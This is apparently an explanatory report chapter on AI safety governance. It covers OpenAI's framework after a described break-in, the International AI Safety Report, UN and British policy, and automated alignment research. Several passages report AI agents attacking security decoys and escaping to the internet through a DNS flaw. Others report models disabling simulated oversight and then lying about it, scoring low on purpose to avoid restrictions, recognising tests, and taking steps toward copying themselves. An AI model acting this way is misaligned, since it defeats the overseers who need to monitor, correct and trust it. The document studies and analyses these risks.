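Making long-range autonomy a Tracked Category would probably not have been enough, because High status mostly brings safeguards at release and these agents were still in testing. But tracking would have obliged OpenAI to develop a test for undirected attacks, which it turned out to be able to do quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a set of decoys based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. A model could either attempt its assigned task or attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol,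 without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra, a newer model, never did.

This weakens the claim that such behaviour was too hard to measure, though a test is easier to write after an incident has shown what to look for. The result for Astra is uncertain because OpenAI's post did not give the number of tests. A model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate as high as 3 percent, and at that rate about 30 of every 1,000 agents would attack. Astra might also have left the decoys alone because it recognised them.

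### The pauses and the first Critical model

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers with the ability to execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored code execution fairly soon in a more restricted form, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "a good time to slow down", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

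Meanwhile, OpenAI had to decide how to apply the framework's instruction for Critical models to Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Further tests removed most of the doubt. In one, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it released the model, but let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities.

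The best evidence for OpenAI's approach is that the company set a threshold before any model was near it, and when a model crossed it, OpenAI said so publicly and accepted delays and costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

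OpenAI followed the rest of the instruction less closely. It was supposed to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls while other work waited. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. Without a written standard, an outsider cannot tell whether the 27 days from the first warning to the release were long enough to meet it, though OpenAI can argue that it specified the safeguards in practice and described many of them in public.

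A yearly review can also be too infrequent. OpenAI's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity came only about seven months after its first rated High.

In a second escape on 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the network's settings for DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, to gain limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, so the good decoy results of early September had not established that even models of the same family would stay within their limits.

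### Old categories, new practice

In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework because it needed to go beyond its existing approach. It seems not to have published a new version by early December. The April 2025 thresholds remain in use, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI placed a second model at the top level.

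It is also unclear who is doing the rewriting. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, the advisory group and the board's safety committee continue to oversee decisions, but somebody has to study the Research Categories. That work is slower, and no release date forces anyone to finish it.

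In practice, OpenAI already does much more than study the risks that the break-in exposed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to employee use, and then to public release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 16 November it announced that four outside groups, including METR, would start examining its models and monitoring from inside the company. These measures directly address long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. But OpenAI took them after an incident, and neither risk will have its own threshold until the company changes the framework.

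At the end of November OpenAI suggested a different way to set thresholds. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it wants to base them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words or word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Developers can calculate perplexity precisely, and a model has little opportunity to hide an ability, because the score comes from its ordinary training. But perplexity does not measure any particular danger, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to break out of a test.

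OpenAI's proposal allows for this by separating when a model is examined from what the examination covers. The score would determine when a developer has to stop and show that its safeguards are sufficient, and at the first threshold the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. A risk could then delay a model without a precise measurement of its own. Someone would still have to judge whether the monitoring works, and a model skilled at undermining safeguards is the one most likely to mislead them.

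## Waiting for evidence in the International AI Safety Report and in British policy

Under OpenAI's framework, a risk that nobody can measure cannot delay a release. Governments also have to decide how much evidence they need before they pass a law, and Britain has put more effort than most countries into collecting it. It started the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on the most capable AI systems, and in November 2023 it set up a state institute to test them. In 2024 ministers promised a bill on these systems, but by September 2026 they had not introduced it.

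### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

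This problem arose before the report was published. The text was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results from a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, Bengio among them, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note warning that AI had become more capable since the text was finished, and that nobody yet had the information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

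*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns more strongly about early action, saying that governments could entrench measures that don't work or even adopt harmful ones. The risk of entrenchment makes the choice harder, because a useless rule matters less if legislators can easily repeal it.

The 2025 edition mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Policymakers can use if-then commitments, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The second option shifts the burden of uncertainty onto the developer. Suppose nobody can tell whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer can release the model if the government waits for proof of danger, but must add safeguards or hold the model back if it has to prove safety first. Several companies applied something like this rule to themselves in 2025,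 as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Waiting for stronger evidence also assumes that the evidence will get stronger. For cyberattacks and AI-generated fakes it has. But Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A simple calculation shows how this affects what a government can learn. Let p be the share of models that are dangerous and d the share of dangerous models that a test catches, and assume the test never flags a safe model. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is:

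p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If one model in ten is dangerous and the test catches 90 percent of those, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45 percent of them, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.8 percent. A government that repeated the same test every year could learn less from each new result.

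### Who writes the report

The countries at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government started the work and still supplies much of the staff. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the full report, with contributions from 96 experts, followed in January 2025.

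Governments nominate an advisory panel, which reads a draft of the report. Senior researchers, campaign groups and companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also comment. The writers then make the changes they think appropriate. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each climate report line by line. Governments cannot remove findings they dislike from the AI report, but they have not endorsed the findings either, so British ministers can welcome the report without accepting anything in it.

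The summit set the broad subject, and the writers decided the details. For 2026 they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They explained that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, would cover the wider effects of AI. Unlike OpenAI, which gave poorly understood risks a weaker status, Bengio and colleagues gave them more of the report.

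The International AI Safety Report records disagreement as a range of opinion. On loss of control, the 2025 edition says that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. This is honest, but the section doesn't give a probability or the number of experts who hold each view. In the earlier worked example, waiting, preparing and acting immediately were each best over a different range of probabilities. "Implausible", "modest" and "likely" could easily fall into those three ranges, so a minister could cite the report in support of any of the three policies.

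The 2025 panel included a United States nominee from the Department of Commerce. The countries listed for 2026 include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The two editions came out thirteen months apart, with two short updates in between, so the team publishes reviews far more often than AI100, which does so every five years. Even so, its reviews quickly go out of date. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it more than triples in a year.

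### Loss of control in the two editions

Both editions concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, that experts disagreed about future ones, and that dealing with the risk might take a lot of preparation. The evidence used changed considerably between editions.

In 2025 much of the argument was theoretical. Bengio's team asked whether future systems would be able to undermine human control and whether they would do so. They drew on mathematical models in which most goals give a capable system a reason to avoid interference. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone has switched it off. The team also explained that these mathematical models might mislead, because some assume a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and because nobody yet knows how to identify a "goal"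 inside a general-purpose AI model. The experimental evidence was modest. One outside group found that OpenAI's o1 model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, meaning the pursuit of a goal by evading oversight.

By 2026 the International AI Safety Report could cite many more experiments. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system, then made false statements about it when questioned. In others, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their use. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its working notes that a task might be a test. Other evidence was reassuring. Models still lost track of long tasks, and in tests by the AI Security Institute they were good at obtaining computing power but less consistent at the other steps needed to copy themselves.

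Researchers designed many of these laboratory situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results show that a model can behave badly, but are little guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues accept this limitation, and write that there is not enough evidence to tell how today's behaviour will carry over to more capable systems.

Their most useful addition was a third question, about where people use AI systems. They ask how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. An AI agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. A government could limit AI's access and permissions in power grids, for example, without first working out when dangerous abilities will arrive.

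The 2025 International AI Safety Report warned that if progress was extremely rapid and deceptive systems were common, "waiting until the risk becomes clear would not necessarily leave enough time". The 2026 edition's section on loss of control doesn't repeat this warning. It adds that researchers still struggle to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before governments should make safeguards mandatory. So a government that wants to wait for strong enough evidence can't learn from the report how strong that evidence must be.

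Five months later, the break-in at Hugging Face provided real-world evidence, though it was not a loss of control as the report defines it.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and must report every year. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2 to approve the panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, although two of the members are American. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

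The panel released its first findings, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. The report describes the evidence dilemma much as Bengio had the year before. It also says that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence of AI agents breaking their instructions is building up. The executive summary doesn't include the assurance, which Bengio and colleagues had given in February, that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control. The panel's members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings, but none of them has to endorse every point.

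Most of the panel's subjects are broader than the international report's, including jobs, education, human rights, culture and the gap between rich and poor countries. The panel estimates that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, so it could grow eightfold between one annual report and the next.

The resolution that created the panel limits it to non-military uses of AI. This is a serious gap for loss of control, because armed forces have strong reasons to give AI systems access to critical equipment before their rivals do. The panel must also be relevant to policy without recommending any. The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, can recommend policy, and he told governments "do not wait" when he launched the findings (UN News, 2026). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Governments discussed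 the preliminary report in Geneva within a week, but they don't have to respond to it.

### The argument over evidence-based policy

Some contributors to the international report disagree publicly about what governments should do with evidence like this. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor helped write both editions, and Arvind Narayanan has been a senior adviser.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Science* by 20 researchers, argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce more evidence. It also says that the standard for credible evidence varies from one area of AI policy to another, as Beckwith (2025) notes in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*. The researchers' proposals include encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about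 safety, tracking harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. They see expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to speed up the search for evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, they call the International AI Safety Report a starting point and suggest that governments help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Most of the same researchers had proposed in 2024 that governments work out in advance which findings would call for which policies.

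In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is essential but worry that demands for it could be used to delay AI regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research to put off regulation. The paper's references include *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, an essay from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in the AI industry.

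They also argue that a government that acts only on strong evidence will tend to neglect dangers that are new, hard to measure or hidden inside a company. Researchers can more easily document harms that are familiar and easy to count, and AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to find out more, and they list 15 ways to do it, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

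The comparison with tobacco has limits. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the companies disputed it. But evidence about loss of control is thin, and someone who asks for more may be sincere. A good test of sincerity is whether they also support rules that would produce that evidence. A company that demands proof of danger while opposing any duty to disclose its test results is asking for evidence that only it can supply.

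Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and think people can limit how much power AI is given. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to rely on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. A hospital with secure computers and good backups is safer whether a criminal or an AI agent attacks it. Drastic measures to contain superintelligence could do damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies and leaving fewer people able to find its flaws.

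The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* doesn't rule out acting before the evidence is clear, but it calls for a stronger justification when a measure restricts people on the basis of expected harm, especially if a less restrictive one would help. This is reasonable for risks society can recover from, but less convincing for a permanent loss of control, since resilience depends on surviving the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this scenario is speculative, so their argument still depends on how likely such a loss of control is.

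All three groups want governments to collect evidence instead of waiting for it to appear, and all favour more disclosure, monitoring of harm and independent research. (Narayanan also signed the Science article.) They disagree mainly about what else to do in the meantime. A law requiring developers to share safety information would therefore have support from people who disagree about other measures, and it is a fair minimum to expect from a government that says it is waiting for evidence.

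### Britain decides to wait

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Ministers did not plan a new law at first, because they feared rigid rules would hold back useful products. They expected to run a trial period and then give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles.

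Leaving AI to existing regulators suits a danger that belongs to one industry. The medicines regulator, for example, knows how to assess software that reads X-rays. But loss of control doesn't belong to any industry, and in 2026 Britain still had no regulator dedicated to AI, although at least 13 had some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Harper, who served in Sunak's cabinet, opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing ones to weigh the principles against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

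Sunak gave the clearest reason for waiting in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, when he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. His ministers made this official policy in February 2024, in their response to comments on the white paper. They accepted that the most capable general-purpose systems were a challenge to regulate industry by industry, and that every country would need to legislate once its understanding of the risks had matured.

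| Date | The government's position | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Existing regulators apply five principles without a new law | The end of a trial period |
| February 2024 | Legislation will be necessary once people understand the risks better | Several general conditions, and an update due by the end of 2024 |
| May 2024 | Britain and other governments will propose shared risk thresholds | The Paris AI summit of February 2025 |
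| July 2024 | A new Labour government will seek to legislate on the most powerful models | No date |
| November 2024 | Ministers expect a bill in 2025 | The promised bill |
| September 2026 | The government's AI update lists no bill on frontier models | No date |

### What evidence would have been enough?

The February 2024 response came closest to answering this. Ministers would consider binding rules if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and they had found a well-targeted remedy. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would follow voluntary measures, and conclude that existing legal powers were not enough. Finally, they would need to be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

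These are sensible considerations, but none is evidence that anyone could recognise when it arrived. The response did not specify a test result, a type of incident or an official who would decide that understanding had matured. The condition about innovation is also unrelated to how dangerous AI is, so the government could have had complete proof of a danger and still found a reason to wait.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain, 26 other countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks from a model would become severe without safeguards, and planned to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, and Britain did not sign it.

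By then Labour had won the election of July 2024, having promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Governments usually promise regulation only when they think they understand a problem well enough to regulate it, so Labour's promise should have settled the case against waiting until the risks were clearer. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim but included no bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would come the following year. It would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, more independence from ministers.

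The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration, and in June that they had put it off for at least another year to prepare a broader one that also dealt with copyright. This caution may be justified, because almost all the companies the bill would cover are American and could respond by keeping their newest models away from British users and testers. But these are reasons of trade and diplomacy, so Britain was no longer waiting mainly for evidence, and no finding in the international report would have ended the delay.

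According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness complained to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had announced no plan to deal with the broad range of current risks in "their own" international report. The witness had also heard that ministers had pushed the consultation on the bill into the new year, and quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A law with that scope could be sensible, since rules for a dangerous model should be ready before the model is. But unless the law defines "tomorrow's models" by something measurable, a model could come into use before any rule applies to it.

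Pressure for a law grew during 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has promoted his own AI bill since 2023, argued in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that Britain could no longer accept a "wait and see" approach. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes an inquiry in which the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked what regulation might be necessary to protect human rights and what this implied for future laws. The final witness was the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a committee transcript. In his foreword to the 2026 international report, Narayan had promised continued support for research and for the AI Security Institute, but had not mentioned legislation.

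On 14 September 2026 the committee called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government's update on its AI work had listed no bill on frontier models.

The committee's bill would be much broader than the one Labour promised. A narrow law on future models would not help someone unfairly turned down for a job today because of an algorithm. But a broad law takes longer to write and gives more people a reason to oppose it, so measures against loss of control could wait years for agreement on copyright or facial recognition. The government could avoid that delay by passing a short law on safety reporting first.

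### The AI Security Institute as preparation

The best defence of the British approach is that the government prepared while it waited. In 2023 ministers set up a taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute has recruited researchers who could have worked for the leading companies. It tests models before and after release, and publishes software that other testers can use. For example, in the self-copying experiments in the 2026 international report, it broke a vague fear into separate steps and measured each one.

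This was well worth doing. The institute makes Britain more likely to notice and understand a warning, and it provides much of the evidence a future law would need. Bommasani, Casper and Narayanan could all support that.

But the institute depends on companies to give it access voluntarily, and it can't order them to delay or withdraw a model. The bill included Kyle's plan to make the testing agreements binding, so when the government delayed the bill, it also delayed some of its own preparation.

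The earlier worked example shows why this matters. There, waiting required about a 91 percent chance of a timely response, which took four steps: a warning, its recognition, enough time and action. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has. The chance that all four succeed is then 41 percent. If an excellent institute raises the first two steps to 99 percent and leaves the others unchanged, the total is:

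0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 63%

Even a nearly perfect warning system leaves the chance well below 91 percent. If new legal powers also raised the last two steps to 95 percent, the chance would reach 88 percent. These figures are only illustrations, but on them a faster legal response would raise the chance a great deal, and further improvements in testing would barely change it.

British laws on technology can take years to come into force. The government published its white paper on online harms in April 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first main duties on companies took effect in March 2025, almost six years after the white paper. But Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic.

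The government could do the same for AI by drafting emergency powers now, letting Parliament examine them, and stating which of the institute's findings would lead ministers to introduce them. It seems not to have published such a draft as of September 2026.

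## Leaving hard problems to more capable AI

British ministers postponed their AI law on the assumption that people would write it later. Some AI researchers would postpone the hardest safety work because they expect later AI systems to do it better than people can now. They mostly mean alignment, which is making an AI system reliably do what people intend, even when it is far more capable than the people checking it. Robin Hanson wanted to save money for future researchers who would know more. On this newer view, those researchers will be software, so their labour will be cheap and plentiful.

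### OpenAI's Superalignment project

The best-known attempt to act on this idea began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. Its main technique at the time, training models on human feedback, works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. A new team led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would try to solve the core technical problems in four years.

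OpenAI's team would start by building an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a person. It would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align more capable systems step by step. To align the first automated researcher, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge work that is hard to judge, and would study how training on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

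OpenAI promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over the four years. This most naturally means a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, that amount would fall from 20 percent of the total in July 2023 to 10 percent a year later and 1.25 percent by July 2027.

In December 2023 the team published a paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, which used a weak AI model as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. A model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, labelled the answers to a set of problems, and the much stronger GPT-4 learned from those flawed labels. The team measured the share of the gap between the two models that the student recovered:

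(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling here is GPT-4's score when it learns from correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically scored between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its teacher but well below the ceiling.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team never received the promised 20 percent.

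The project had named leaders, a deadline and a budget, far more than came out of the 2009 AAAI panel, but it lasted less than a quarter of its planned time. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the company provide the computing power it had promised. We can learn little from the project's end about whether an automated alignment researcher is possible, but it shows that a company can promise resources to a long-term problem and then find more pressing uses for them.

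### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller argument for relying on AI in this way in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He warns that developers may become able to build more capable AI than they can build safely. AI labour can speed up capability gains through a feedback loop, since better AI does better AI research. But safe AI systems can also do safety research, which lets people safely use more capable systems, and those systems can do even better safety research.

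Carlsmith wants the loop in which AI labour improves safety to outpace or restrain the loop in which it speeds up AI development. If AI labour speeds up development but does little for safety, he expects disaster unless alignment is fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal.

He has more in mind than alignment research. His "security factors" include safety progress, risk evaluation, and the ability to restrain AI development when necessary. AI could help with restraint by designing devices that let countries verify each other's promises about computer chips. It could also fix security flaws in ordinary software, so that a rogue system would have fewer computers to take over.

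The timing depends on what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet overpower people, given the precautions in place. He isn't sure that this period will occur, and it may be short if it does, which makes it a natural time for developers to slow down. A company that simply expects later AI to solve the hard problems has a reason to hurry toward more capable systems, but Carlsmith's argument favors stopping to use the ones it has.

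Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. People may be unable to judge the AI's safety work, the AI may deliberately do that work badly, and any system good enough to help may also be able to escape. There may also be too little time or political will. In a follow-up essay in April 2025, he concluded that "we have a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, though there are many ways to fail.

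### What can wait and what cannot

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress and new problems in less than a decade. Some people conclude that only alignment needs work today, because an aligned superintelligence would deal with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, but not for those that arrive before AI can help with them, or those where the best chance to act passes before then.

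MacAskill and Moorhouse give searching for new drugs by hand as an example of work that can often wait. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, a large investment in manual searching now mostly helps patients in the few years before that happens, which is still a good reason to do some of it. Nanotechnology can mostly wait too, because it will probably come late in the period of rapid change, when AI advisers are already very capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to become experts in it, since it could affect other problems.

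Preventing people from using AI to seize power can't be left to more capable AI. A small group could use only moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI, because an AI can take over more easily with the help of people who already hold some power.

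An agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence cannot wait either, because both sides have a reason to sign only while neither knows who will win. Suppose each country has an even chance of winning, and values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so that the first part of its share matters most. If the winner takes everything, each country's expected value is 0.5. If the winner must leave the loser 20 percent, it is:

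0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

Both countries should sign the agreement, but once the race is over, the winner gets 1 by breaking it and only about 0.89 by keeping it. So the agreement achieves little unless it binds the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it is very hard to make a promise to keep it credible.

They also recommend work that would make this help available sooner, such as collecting good data for training useful AI tools, or changing the rules that keep officials from using the best models. They suggest agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Governments would then know when the time for preparation was running out.

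By the same test, people can leave the alignment of superintelligence only to weaker systems that they already have reason to trust, not to an aligned superintelligence. It therefore matters how good those weaker systems are at research.

### Two tests of automated researchers

Two studies from the summer of 2026 got very different answers, even though both relied mainly on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In the more encouraging one, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. (Kirchner, now at Anthropic, had worked on the weak-to-strong paper at OpenAI.)

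Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method, and trained the model with it for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, and the agent tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

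(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 60 percent to 80 percent would therefore get 0.5. The program combined these shares by multiplying them together and taking a root, so a method got zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The leading methods reduced all ten faults on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues chose one method for each fault and found it also worked on a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

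For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas for correcting seven of the ten faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

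Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. Even so, a cheap system that can make 150 attempts at a safety problem and keep the best is very useful if the scores are reliable.

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents no score to improve. It used the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent had six days for each question,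 $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had not expected them to manage this. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up on its early ideas within 14 hours and argued that no detector of the right kind could exist, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents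 finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar faults when given one of the same questions, except that it spent all its credit in just over two days. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

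If AI remains much better at engineering than at judgement, a sweet spot will be worth less than it seems. Suppose people must do a share h of safety research at the usual speed, and AI does the rest k times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If humans must do 20 percent of the work and AI does the rest ten times faster, a six-month sweet spot yields about 21 months' worth of research, not the 60 that a tenfold speed-up suggests. Even if AI did its share instantly, the human share would limit the total to 30 months' worth. Training more people to judge this research should therefore start early.

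### When nobody can check the answer

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why success on problems that can be scored may not carry over to the rest of alignment. They are most concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one, and deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a new system is safe. Developers cannot settle whether a system is safe by giving it a chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it does.

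People gave the agents that Chen and colleagues tested a great deal of help by deciding beforehand what counted as deception and building several ways to measure it. When agents worked toward a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise well. A fault that first appears in a more capable model has no benchmark, and a model preparing a treacherous turn would do well on any benchmark it recognised.

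Training can also make errors harder to find. If people reward an AI for research that looks right to them, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, but the reward doesn't discourage the ones they miss. The AI may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test.

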